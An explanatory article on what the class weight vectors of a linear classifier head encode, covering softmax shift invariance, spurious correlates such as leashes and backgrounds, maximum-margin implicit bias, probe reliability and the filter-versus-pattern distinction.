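# What the weight vector of a class in a linear classifier encodes besides the class itself

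## The linear head and what it means for a weight vector to respond to a concept

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "cat" or "car". Most modern image classifiers are neural networks with two parts. A long stack of layers, the feature extractor, turns the picture into a list of numbers, the feature vector, written h. A single last layer, the linear head, turns the feature vector into one score per class. For each class k the linear head holds a list of weights as long as h, the class weight vector w_k, and one extra number, the bias b_k. The score of class k, its logit, is

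z_k = w_k · h + b_k

where the dot product multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. A class weight vector therefore fixes how much each feature counts for or against its class. Whether the vector for "dog" counts only evidence of dogs, or also fur, wolves, leashes and parks, is harder to settle than the simple formula suggests, partly because the question has several meanings.

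Logits can be negative or larger than one, so classifiers convert them into probabilities. When each image has exactly one label, the usual conversion is the softmax, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which makes every score positive and divides by the total. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* gives the example of logits 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 for cat, chicken and dog, which become probabilities of 21%, 69% and 10%. When an image can have several labels at once ("dog", "leash", "park"), engineers give each class its own sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k)), which converts that class's logit independently of the others.

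Researchers also train linear classifiers to study an existing network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers, since training a probe fits its own weights to the network's features without altering the network. A leash probe has a weight vector and a bias, like a row of the linear head, but it is trained on "leash" and "no leash" labels, and no part of the network uses its output.

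### What "dog" might contain besides dogs

The other concepts that the weight vector for "dog" might respond to fall into four groups. The first is the dog's parts and attributes, such as fur or a wet nose, which cats also have. The second is similar classes, such as wolf, which look much like dogs. The third is objects that often appear in photographs with dogs, such as a leash or a tennis ball. The fourth is the surrounding scene, such as a park.

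Fur is legitimate but incomplete evidence for a dog, while a leash is a shortcut that fails on strays. The dog class's weight on wolf features could plausibly be positive, because wolves look like dogs, or negative, if "wolf" is also a class and the classifier has to tell the two apart.

The course notes *CS231n_Notes_1.2* describe the simplest case of weights that encode a class's usual surroundings, a linear classifier that works directly on pixels. Its weight vector for "ship" would probably have positive weights on blue, because ships tend to have water around them. The classifier has no feature extractor, so only the weights can encode the water. This kind of encoding is harder to see in deep networks.

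### Scores are relative

Suppose a classifier has three classes and three features, with all biases zero. The feature "dog evidence" stands for whatever is distinctive of dogs, such as muzzle shape.

| Class | Dog evidence | Fur | Leash |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| cat | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. Four images then give these results:

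| Features present | Logits (dog, cat, car) | Probability of dog |
|---|---|---|
| fur | 2, 2, 0 | 47% |
| fur, leash | 3, 2, 0 | 71% |
| dog evidence, fur | 5, 2, 0 | 95% |
| dog evidence, fur, leash | 6, 2, 0 | 98% |

Fur has a solid positive weight in the dog row, yet it does nothing to tell dogs from cats. An image that shows only fur leaves the two tied at 47% and pushes car down to 6%. The reason is that softmax predictions depend on differences between logits. The log of the ratio between two probabilities is

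log(p_dog / p_cat) = (w_dog − w_cat) · h + (b_dog − b_cat)

and here w_dog − w_cat is (3, 0, 1), with a zero for fur. Against car the difference is (3, 2, 1), and fur counts. The University of Edinburgh's *Softmax regression* notes put the general point as a warning: a large weight on a feature need not favour its class, because another class may have a larger one.

Adding the same vector a to every class weight vector leaves the probabilities unchanged. Each logit rises by a · h, so the softmax multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor. For instance, subtracting 3 from every fur weight gives −1 for dog, −1 for cat and −3 for car. The classifier behaves the same on every image, but anyone reading only the dog row would now conclude that fur counts against dogs.

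This ambiguity also affects methods that explain one logit at a time. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) showed that such a shift can brighten or erase regions of a heat map of "dog evidence" without changing any class probability. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) covers a deliberate version, in which someone trains a model to produce misleading heat maps without hurting its decisions.

*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that the softmax cancels any shift shared by all the class weight vectors, so training exerts no pressure to tie that shift to image content. For one training image, gradient descent moves each w_k in proportion to (y_k − p_k)h, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. These coefficients sum to zero over the classes, so the sum of the class weight vectors stays at its initial value. If training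 also penalises large weights, a single solution becomes optimal, as the University of Edinburgh notes explain. With the common squared penalty, the class weight vectors in that solution sum to zero. The shift in a real network therefore comes from the initial weights and the penalty, and carries no information about dogs.

A sensible fix is to subtract the average class weight vector from each row, so that each weight is relative to the average class. In the toy example, fur then has a weight of +2/3 for dog and cat, and −4/3 for car. But if "rabbit", also with a fur weight of 2, replaced "car", the centred weight would be zero for all three classes. So a claim that "dog" responds to fur is incomplete without the list of classes dog is compared with.

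Sigmoid heads don't have this problem. Adding a vector to w_dog changes the probability of the dog label, and changes to other classes' weights can't cancel the effect. The sign of a weight alone therefore shows whether more of the feature makes "dog" more or less probable.

### Four claims behind the word "respond"

Someone who writes that the dog weight vector responds to leashes may mean any of the following:

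1. The vector has a positive dot product with a concept vector for leashes, that is, with a direction in feature space that stands for "leash".
2. Adding a leash to an image raises the dog logit.
3. The classifier's decisions depend on leashes.
4. A person who inspects the weight vector can find the leash in it.

None of the four guarantees the others.

The dot product takes the least computation. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) reviews the standard way to find a concept vector c, which is to train a probe to separate images with the concept from images without it and use the probe's weight vector. A popular score, TCAV, is then the share of a class's images for which a small step along c would raise the class score. On the feature vector just before the linear head, the gradient of the dog logit is w_dog for every image, so the dog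 class's TCAV score is 1 if w_dog · c is positive and 0 otherwise.

Such a score measures association. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model that uses only an animal's colour, and data in which 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The concept vectors for "cat" and "white" may be close together, so the score can link "cat" to the output, even though replacing a white cat with a white dog would not change the output.

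The dot product of a class's weight vector and a probe's concept vector also depends on how the features are scaled and mixed. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two networks have linear heads that produce identical scores on every input, their feature vectors are related by an invertible linear map (given some technical conditions, chiefly that the features span the whole space). Conversely, applying any invertible linear map to the features leaves the scores unchanged if the head is adjusted to compensate. This preserves the dot product of a weight vector with a feature vector, but it can change the dot product of two weight vectors, and a probe's concept vector is a weight vector. For example, w = (3, −1) and a probe c = (1, 2) have a dot product of 1. If we halve the second feature on all images and double the second weight in both vectors, the classifier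 and the probe give the same outputs as before, but the dot product becomes (3, −2) · (1, 4) = −5. A concept vector made from a change in features (h with a leash minus h without) avoids this problem because it transforms as the features do, so its dot product with w stays the same.

In research on language models, the "linear representation hypothesis", the idea that networks store concepts as directions, is similarly ambiguous. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates three versions: pairs of examples that differ in a concept share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues showed in 2024 that the three coincide under a suitable inner product, which in general is not the ordinary dot product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims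 that differ in which representations count as the same.

The second claim, about adding a leash, concerns an intervention on the image. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines the effect of a concept as the average output when an intervention makes the concept present, minus the average output when an intervention makes it absent. Even in the toy classifier, this effect can have the opposite sign from the concept's weight. Suppose a broad harness and leash cover part of the dog, so that the leash feature rises by 1 while fur drops by 0.5 and dog evidence by 0.1. The dog logit changes by 1 − 1 − 0.3 = −0.3, so adding the leash lowers the score even though the leash weight is positive.

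A higher logit also doesn't have to change the decision. In the table above, a leash takes a clearly visible dog from 95% to 98%, and the label is "dog" either way. On an image that shows only fur, the same leash breaks a tie. The weights and the images the classifier is given therefore together determine how much its decisions depend on leashes. Philosophers make a related distinction. Harding's "use criterion", as *Representation in large language models* (2025) presents it, requires a system to use a piece of information for its task, not merely carry it.

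An image classifier can depend heavily on backgrounds. In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, Setpal and Liu (2026) fine-tuned ResNet-50, a common network, on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. Accuracy was 98% on ordinary images but 41% on images with the backgrounds swapped, where guessing between the two classes would give 50%. These results show that the network's decisions depend on the background, but they don't establish what the two weight vectors encode.

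Finding the concept by inspection is the most demanding of the four, because a real feature vector has no column names like those in the toy table. Yeh and colleagues describe one approach, which approximates w_k as a sum of a few concept vectors with non-negative coefficients, w_k ≈ α_1 c_1 + … + α_m c_m. A sizeable coefficient on "leash" would then count as finding the concept. This approach can miss the concept even when leashes affect decisions, for instance because nobody put "leash" on the list of concepts. A successful leash probe doesn't help either, because it shows that h contains information about leashes, which would be true even if every class gave that information a weight of zero.

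### Two places where a leash can enter

When a leash raises the dog logit, the rise equals w_dog · Δh, where Δh is the change in the feature vector. This can happen in two ways. The feature extractor may produce a separate leash feature that the head weights positively, as in the table. Or the head may give leashes no weight, while a leash in view raises the "dog evidence" feature itself. If a leash raises dog evidence by 1/3, the logit rises by 3 × 1/3 = 1, as before.

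Heat maps over the image can't distinguish a leash feature from a dog feature that fires on leashes, because either would produce a bright spot over the leash. Setpal and Liu write each logit as a sum over positions in the last layer's grid and split it into a part from the object and a part from the background. Both parts are computed with the same class weights, and the formula doesn't mark either as irrelevant.

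Whether the context is in the weights or in the features can depend on the coordinates used to describe the features. Suppose the extractor in the second case also keeps a separate leash feature that the head ignores. The two networks are then the same classifier in different coordinates, because adding a third of the leash feature to dog evidence and removing the leash weight turns one into the other. A test that doesn't depend on the coordinates is whether some other linear head, on the same features, could ignore leashes and still recognise dogs. If one could, the context is in the weights, and a new head can remove it, here by giving the leash feature a weight of −1 to offset its share of dog evidence. If the extractor has merged muzzles and leashes into one number and kept no separate trace of either, the context is in the features, and no choice of w_dog can remove it.

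## How training gives weight to correlated concepts

Even when the features would allow a head to ignore leashes, training may still give leashes weight. Engineers usually train a linear head to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over the N training images, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to an image's correct label. They often add weight decay, a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. At the minimum, the gradient for each class weight vector is zero, which rearranges to

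λ w_k = (1/N) Σ_i (1[y_i = k] − p_k(x_i)) h_i

where h_i is the feature vector of image x_i, p_k(x_i) is the probability of class k for that image, and 1[y_i = k] is 1 if the image's label is k and 0 otherwise.

A trained weight vector is a weighted sum of the training images' feature vectors. For "dog", each dog image has a coefficient of 1 − p_dog and every other image has −p_dog, where p_dog is the probability of "dog" that the classifier gives the image. A dog image with a 98% probability has a coefficient of 0.02, while one with 60% has 0.40, twenty times as much. A wolf image with a 30% probability of "dog" has a coefficient of −0.30, and a car image with 0.1% has −0.001. The weight vector is therefore roughly the features of the class's own hard images minus the features of images that the classifier confuses with it.

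If training does not penalize the bias, the positive and negative coefficients have the same total size. w_dog is then proportional to the average of the hard dog images minus the average of the images mistaken for dogs, with each image weighted by its coefficient. Suppose that, with this weighting, fur appears in 90% of the hard dog images, leashes in 30% and snow in 10%. Among the images mistaken for dogs, the figures are 80%, 5% and 30%, because many of them show wolves. The weights are then proportional to 0.10 for fur, 0.25 for leashes and −0.20 for snow. Fur gets a smaller weight than leashes, even though dogs have fur far more often, because the animals mistaken for dogs have it too.

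Anything that appears with dogs more often than with their look-alikes therefore gets a positive weight, whether or not it is part of a dog. The subtraction mostly involves similar classes, because the classifier confuses them with dogs most often. Features that dogs and wolves share largely cancel, and features peculiar to wolves, including their usual surroundings, tend to count against "dog".

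The formula describes the solution but doesn't give a way to compute it, since the probabilities on the right depend on the weights on the left. Simple cases with a known solution show how large the weight on a leash can get.

### A worked case: one dog feature and one leash feature

Suppose that dogs are in half of all images. A dog feature fires on 90% of dog images and 10% of the others. A leash appears in 30% of dog images and 3% of the others. The two features are independent given the label, meaning that among dogs (and among non-dogs) the presence of a leash says nothing about whether the dog feature fires. With two classes, one weight vector and a sigmoid are enough. (In a two-class softmax, the weights below are the differences w_dog − w_other.)

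By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of "dog" are a sum of one term per feature. The dog feature contributes log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 when it fires and log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 when it doesn't. Its ideal weight is the difference, log 81 = 4.39. The leash's ideal weight is

log(0.30/0.03) − log(0.70/0.97) = 2.30 + 0.33 = 2.63

and the bias is −2.52. These weights give the correct probability for every combination of features, so no other classifier on these two features can have a lower expected loss.

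A leash raises the probability of "dog" from 87% to 99% when the dog feature fires, and from 7% to 53% when it doesn't, which changes the decision. Yet the leash improves accuracy only from 90% to 90.15%, because among examples where the dog feature doesn't fire, leashed non-dogs are almost as common as leashed dogs. Cross-entropy, which training minimises, improves more, falling from 0.325 to 0.295. If 30% of the non-dogs also wore leashes after deployment, accuracy would drop to 78%, while a classifier that ignores leashes would stay at 90%.

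*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves a general version of this calculation for one core feature and any number of shortcuts. Each feature takes a positive or negative value of fixed size, and the features are independent given the label. With unlimited data and no penalty, each weight equals the log-odds that the feature agrees with the label, divided by the feature's size. A shortcut that an editor randomises in every training image gets a weight of zero. In Alavi's simulations, randomising it in only half the images left it with some weight.

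Because the contributions add up, several weak shortcuts can outweigh a strong feature. Suppose the dog feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and contributes log 19 = 2.94, while leash, tennis ball and park each agree 80% of the time and contribute log 4 = 1.39. An image of a dog without any of these three gets a score of 2.94 − 4.16 = −1.22, so the classifier rejects it even though the dog feature is active.

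Now make the dog feature perfect, so that it fires on every dog and on nothing else. Without a penalty, the best weights are then infinite, since doubling a set of weights that already classifies everything correctly always lowers the loss. The usual way to pick a direction is the maximum-margin rule. It takes the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every dog a score of at least 1 and every other image a score of at most −1. The result depends on which combinations the training data contain:

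| Training data | Rule | Dog weight | Leash weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog feature 90% reliable, leash on 30% of dogs and 3% of others | logistic, no penalty | 4.39 | 2.63 |
| Dog feature perfect, leashes on some dogs and some others | maximum margin | 2 | 0 |
| Dog feature perfect, leashes on all dogs and nothing else | maximum margin | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, a dog without a leash has to score 1 and a non-dog without a leash −1, so the dog feature alone has to supply the difference of 2. Any weight on the leash would only add to the sum of squares. How common each combination is doesn't matter, so one dog without a leash in a million images is enough to bring the leash weight to zero.

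In the third row, the two weights must add up to 2. Splitting them equally gives a sum of squares of 1 + 1 = 2, while putting all the weight on the dog feature gives 4. With the equal split, a stray seen after deployment scores 1 − 1 = 0, which is on the decision boundary.

Giving weight to a leash feature in a dog classifier makes sense when the dog feature is noisy, because the leash then supplies information that the dog feature lacks. Under the maximum-margin rule, the leash's weight is zero if the dog feature is perfect and equally strong in every dog image, and the training data include at least one image that breaks the link between leashes and dogs. If dogs and leashes always occur together, every way of dividing the weight between them fits the training images equally well, and the preference for small weights leads to an equal split.

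A weight reflects what a concept adds to the other features, so it doesn't always show whether the concept co-occurs with the class. It can also be non-zero merely to cancel noise in those features. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, built a classifier whose final layer receives only the presence or absence of learned concepts as input. They suggest, as a rough interpretation, that a positive weight means the concept co-occurs with the class and a negative weight means it rarely does. This interpretation can miss co-occurrence, because leashes are ten times as common on dogs as elsewhere in the first row and could be equally so in the second, where their weight is zero.

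### Why gradient descent approaches the maximum margin

The maximum-margin rule matters because ordinary training approaches it by default. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies linear classifiers trained by gradient descent, with no penalty on the weights, on data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. It proves that the weights grow without limit while their direction converges to the maximum-margin direction.

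This happens because an image's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its margin, which is how far its score lies on the correct side of the boundary. As the weights grow, the images with the smallest margins, called support vectors, account for nearly all of the remaining gradient. In the limit, the weight vector is a sum of the support vectors with non-negative coefficients (after flipping the sign of the negative class), so the earlier formula still applies, but only these images contribute to it.

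With several classes and softmax, the limit has the smallest sum of squared weights for which every training image's correct logit exceeds every other logit for that image by at least 1. Soudry and colleagues point out that their result covers the last layer of a deep network if its features stop changing and are separable. *Position* (2026) notes that Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor.

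Under the theorem, the weight vector's direction converges to the maximum-margin direction at a rate of only about 1/log t after t steps, so practical training can stop far from it. In the experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, did not converge to this direction. Weight decay of a fixed strength also generally leads to a different solution.

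The maximum margin also depends on the scale of the features. If the leash feature in the third row of the table takes the values 0 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, the weights become 0.4 for the dog feature and 0.8 for the leash. The leash then supplies 1.6 of the 2 points that separate dogs from the rest, and a stray scores 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so the classifier rejects it. Alavi's theorem gives the same rule for features that always agree with the label: each weight is proportional to the feature's size, and each contribution is proportional to the square of that size. In the noisy case without a penalty, however, doubling a feature halves its weight and leaves its contribution unchanged.

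Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, generalise this to correlated features. Whitening a set of features means centring them, removing the correlations between them and rescaling them so that every direction has a variance of 1. If v is the weight vector in whitened coordinates and s_j is the original variance along direction j, the quantity that the maximum-margin rule minimises is

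‖w‖² = Σ_j v_j² / s_j

so weight on high-variance directions is cheap. Weight decay has the same bias, because it penalises the same sum. If backgrounds vary more in feature space than the details of an animal do, both rules favour the background. Whitening the features before training the head removes this advantage.

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds and matching backgrounds. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, extracted its final features and trained a new linear classifier on them with weight decay. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination of bird and background the classifier handles worst) by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped significantly on CelebA, where the task is to detect hair colour and gender is the spurious cue. The extracted features were the same with and without whitening, so at least part of the problem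 on Waterbirds came from how training set the weights.

On MultiNLI, a text dataset in which negation words correlate with the label, whitening made no significant difference. Holstege and colleagues say their method relies on spurious features having high variance, which may not be true of negation words.

### Why perfect dog evidence doesn't keep the leash out

The second row of the table suggests that leashes should rarely get weight in practice, because people can usually tell a dog by its shape alone and any large dataset contains some strays. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why classifiers use such features anyway. It studies tasks in which the true features separate the classes perfectly, and the background takes only two values and is independent of the true features given the label. On the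 simplest such task, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background. The paper identifies two reasons why it uses the background on more realistic tasks.

"Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization" attributes part of the weight on correlated concepts to an effect it calls geometric skew. In its experiments with MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), separating more images by a fixed margin required a longer weight vector, probably because larger samples contain harder images. If most dogs in a dataset have leashes, the dogs that are hardest to classify probably have leashes too. The classifier can use the leash to help separate these dogs, and it then needs only a little weight on the features of the dog itself to classify the few dogs without leashes.

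A small example shows how using a correlated feature can reduce the sum of squared weights. Let the leash feature be +1 or −1, and let dog evidence be positive for dogs and negative for non-dogs. The lowest dog evidence is 0.5 among leashed dogs and 1.5 among strays. The non-dogs have the same values with the signs of both features reversed. A classifier that ignores leashes needs a dog weight of 2 to score every dog at least 1 and every non-dog at most −1, which gives a sum of squares of 4. The maximum-margin solution meets the same requirement with a dog weight of 1 and a leash weight of 0.5, for a sum of 1.25. The leash gets half as much weight as dog evidence, even though dog evidence separates the classes perfectly and the data include strays. A new stray with dog evidence of 0.4 scores −0.1, so the classifier rejects it.

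Nagarajan and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let r be the length of the weight vector needed to separate only the minority images (those whose background contradicts the label) using true features, divided by the length needed for all images. If the background feature is ±1, its weight w_sp satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1

With r = 0.04, the background weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers a score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify any image whose margin was 1. As r approaches 1, the upper bound forces the weight towards zero.

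The other reason, statistical skew, applies when training stops after a finite time. At the start, all images affect the weights about equally. If a ±1 leash feature matches the label on a fraction p of images, the first step raises its weight 2p − 1 times as much as the weight of a dog feature that always matches the label. For p = 0.9, that ratio is 0.8. Later steps increase the dog feature's relative weight, but gradients shrink as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the background's share of the score falls in proportion to 1/log t, where t is training time, and more slowly for stronger correlations. At this rate, halving the share requires squaring the training time.

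To isolate this effect in neural networks, they built a dataset in which a spurious feature agreed with the label in exactly half of the images, then copied those images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying adds no new distinct images, so the maximum-margin solution stays the same. But networks trained on the data with copies relied more on the spurious feature, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

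Weight decay also makes frequencies matter. Suppose the dog feature is perfect and leashes appear on 30% of dogs and 3% of others. If the leash had no weight, all dogs would have the same coefficient and all non-dogs the opposite one. The sum for the leash in the formula at the start of the section would then be positive, so the leash weight can't be zero at the optimum. For λ = 0.01, the weights are about 4.5 for the dog feature and 0.6 for the leash. For λ = 0.0001, they are about 11.9 and 0.9. As λ goes to zero, the leash weight approaches 1.31, half of the 2.63 from the noisy case, while the dog weight grows without limit. The zero in the table therefore holds only in the limit, and a head trained with ordinary weight decay will usually give a correlated concept some weight even when it adds no information.

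These results all treat the features as fixed, but in a deep network the feature extractor is trained too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives that early in training, a network learns a spurious feature faster than the core one when β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α measures how closely the spurious feature follows the label. The factor 2α − 1 has the same form as the first gradient step above. With α = 0.95, the network learns the spurious feature faster at first if the core feature is less than 90% as strong.

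*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network trained on data whose true signal is an exclusive-or of two inputs, which no linear classifier can detect. The data also contain a spurious feature that a linear classifier can use. This feature competes with the signal during training and eventually suppresses it, and it dominates when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible. If something similar happens with leashes, the extractor may never develop good dog features, and the head will have little besides the leash to put weight on. It is unclear how far this carries over to large image classifiers, since both analyses rely on simplified data.

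### Probes pick up other features too

A leash probe is also a linear classifier, so the same forces act on its weights. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a probe will use features of other concepts even in a setting that favours a clean result. Their proof makes these assumptions:

- The feature vector is frozen and splits into two separate blocks, one that changes when the concept changes and one for the network's main task.
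- The concept block alone separates the concept's presence from its absence perfectly, with a linear boundary through the origin.
- The probe is a maximum-margin classifier.
- On the margin points of the best clean probe (the images closest to its boundary), the main-task block also separates the concept labels.

Under these assumptions, the trained probe gives the main-task block a non-zero weight. The proof tilts the clean probe slightly by multiplying its weights by α, a number just below 1, and adding a vector in the main-task block that keeps the total length unchanged. The added vector is √(1 − α²) times as long as the original weight vector. For α = 0.99, the clean part of each score shrinks by 1%, while the added vector has 14% of the original length. If the tilt is small enough, the margin points gain more from the added vector than they lose from the shrinking, and the other images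 are still too far from the boundary to limit the margin. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the clean one, so the clean one can't be the maximum-margin solution.

For a leash probe, the main-task features might be dog features. Suppose the probe's weights are 1 on the leash feature and 0.5 on the dog feature, and the dog class's weights are 0 and 1. The dog class has no weight on the leash feature, so their dot product of 0.5 comes entirely from the probe's weight on the dog feature. It could still be mistaken for evidence that the dog class responds to leashes. Kumar and colleagues prove the same result with the roles reversed, so a dog classifier can also pick up leash features in this way.

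Kumar and colleagues tested how this affects a method that removes a concept from a network's features. The method trains a linear probe for the concept, projects the probe's direction out of the features, and repeats. They applied it to classifiers trained on data in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers didn't use the concept. Removing only the concept would leave such a classifier's accuracy unchanged. On MultiNLI, with negation as the concept, accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept and the main label were correlated in the data used for removal, but not when they were uncorrelated. On two Twitter datasets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60% when the removal data had this correlation.

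In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the concept to be removed was sentence length. Early in the removal process, the probes relied heavily on the main-task features. When the two labels agreed 80% of the time, stopping the removal as soon as accuracy dropped left the classifier with a dependence on length that it didn't have before. Its predicted probability changed by about 25% when the length changed.

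The MultiNLI comparison is good evidence that correlation causes the damage, because the uncorrelated data serve as a control. However, the experiments use text and mostly measure the effects of repeated projections, which can accumulate small errors. They don't show how much of a single leash probe's vector would consist of dog features.

The proof establishes only that the weight isn't zero. Its last assumption is also stronger than it may seem, because it fails if every combination of dog and leash occurs and each feature takes only two values. The margin points then include leashes with and without dogs, so dog features can't separate the leash labels on those points, and the maximum-margin probe gives dog features no weight.

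The assumption behind Kumar and colleagues' result is easy to satisfy with many continuous features, even if those features are noise. Soudry and colleagues show that, for almost every dataset, a maximum-margin classifier has no more support vectors than features. A clean probe on ten leash features therefore has at most ten margin points, and ten more features of pure noise can almost always separate them. The result then applies even though the extra features have nothing to do with leashes. We should therefore expect a real probe to give non-zero weight to another concept's features, and only the size of that weight can indicate whether the two concepts were correlated.

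## Why a weight is not a picture of the class

A feature can get a large weight without containing any information about the class, because a classifier also uses weights to cancel noise in its other features. For example, neuroscientists have trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and inferred that the activity of interest occurred at the sensors with the largest weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues argued in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013) that such conclusions can be badly wrong, and that a surgeon who relied on them might cut the wrong tissue. Their argument applies to linear classifiers in general, including the last layer of an image classifier.

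### Filters and patterns

In their simplest example, one sensor picks up a signal s, which depends on the experimental condition, plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. A second sensor picks up only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers s exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equal in magnitude, even though x₂ contains nothing about the signal. We can infer from two non-zero weights only that at least one sensor carries the signal. Statisticians use the term "suppressor" for a variable like x₂, which predicts nothing alone but improves the prediction by removing noise from another variable.

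Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish two vectors. The extraction filter, w, holds the weights that recover the signal from the features. The activation pattern, a, holds the amount by which each feature changes when the signal changes. For a classifier with a single output ŝ = w · x, the conversion from one to the other is

a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one feature and the output, so each entry of a is the slope we would get by regressing that feature on the output.

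In the example, let s and d be independent, with variances S and D. The covariance matrix has rows (S + D, D) and (D, D). Multiplying it by the weight vector (1, −1) gives (S + D − D, D − D) = (S, 0). The output is s, which has variance S, so dividing by S gives the activation pattern (1, 0), which correctly shows the signal in the first sensor only.

A suppressor's weight can also be positive and larger than the informative feature's weight. In another example from the same paper, the class means differ by 3 in one channel and not at all in the other, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the channel without class information gets twice the weight. Individually, the two channels have correlations of 0.83 and 0.04 with the label, while their weighted combination has a correlation of 0.92.

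Haufe and colleagues also simulated a grid of 64 sensors, with the signal making up 10% of the data. The signal reached the upper left and lower left corners, and a stronger disturbance reached the upper left and upper right. Over 100 datasets, the weights of an unpenalised classifier had an average correlation of 0.44 with the true signal pattern. Penalising the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to zero, raised this to 0.65, and penalising their squares instead raised it to 0.76. The converted patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99 in every case. The classifiers consistently gave large weights to the upper right corner, where there was no signal, so a significance test on those weights would have led to the wrong conclusion that there was signal there.

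### Grass that counts against "dog"

For images, the effect is easiest to see in the formula for linear discriminant analysis, a classical method. Suppose the feature vectors of dog images and of other images follow normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The best linear classifier then has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Multiplying both sides by Σ gives Σw = μ₁ − μ₀, so the activation pattern points along the difference between the class means. Here Σ is the covariance within a class. Using the covariance of all images together changes the length of Σw but not its direction. Researchers often compute this "difference-of-means" direction without training a classifier, by averaging the features of each group and subtracting. The filter w is the same difference multiplied by Σ⁻¹, which corrects for noise that the features share.

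Now take a grass feature that averages 0.6 on dog images and 0.2 on others, with a variance of 0.2 within each group. The dog feature is 1 for dogs and 0 for other images, but half of the grass feature leaks into it, perhaps because the feature extractor learned about dogs mostly from dogs on lawns. The dog feature also has random noise of its own, with variance v. The formula gives

dog weight = 1/v
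grass weight = 0.4/0.2 − 0.5/v = 2 − 0.5/v

In the grass weight, the 2 reflects the fact that grass accompanies dogs, and the 0.5/v corrects for the leak. The less noise the dog feature has of its own, the larger the correction:

| Noise variance v | Dog weight | Grass weight | Difference of means (dog, grass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | (1.2, 0.4) |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0 | (1.2, 0.4) |
| 0.1 | 10 | −3 | (1.2, 0.4) |

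Dogs appear on grass equally often in all three rows, but the grass weight is positive, zero or negative. A zero or negative weight therefore doesn't rule out that a feature accompanies the class, just as the positive weight in the brain example didn't prove it. The formula for trained weights in the previous section gives the same result. Because of the leak, the images that the classifier mistakes for dogs tend to have a lot of grass, and the dogs that are hard for it to classify tend to have little.

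The filter and the pattern have matching signs if the features are uncorrelated within each class, because each weight is then the difference of means divided by that feature's variance. If the variances are also equal, the two vectors are parallel. A penalty on squared weights also brings them closer, because it replaces Σ in the formula with Σ + λI, and the added term outweighs the correlations as λ grows. For v = 0.1, the grass weight changes from negative to positive once λ exceeds 0.15, so the sign of a weight can depend on a training setting that has nothing to do with dogs or grass.

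With a softmax head, the conversion should start from the difference between two class weight vectors, or from centred weight vectors, because adding the same vector to every class's weights changes the pattern of each individual logit.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) describes the same effect geometrically for probes on language models, using pairs of sentences that differ in one property, such as truth. A researcher might want the normal of the plane that separates true sentences from false ones, or the direction in which a representation has to move to change from one to the other. The two directions are the same if every other feature is at right angles to the movement. If another feature is not, the plane has to tilt until it is parallel to that feature, because otherwise changes in the feature would push points across the boundary.

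In the two-sensor example, the signal moves points along (1, 0) and the disturbance moves them along (1, 1). Only weights at right angles to (1, 1) cancel the disturbance, so the weight vector must be a multiple of (1, −1), which is tilted away from the signal direction. This tilt occurs even though the signal and the disturbance are statistically independent. Schouten and Bloem offer this as a geometric argument and don't measure the tilt. They tried to find the two directions separately, but both searches reduced to equations with the same solutions.

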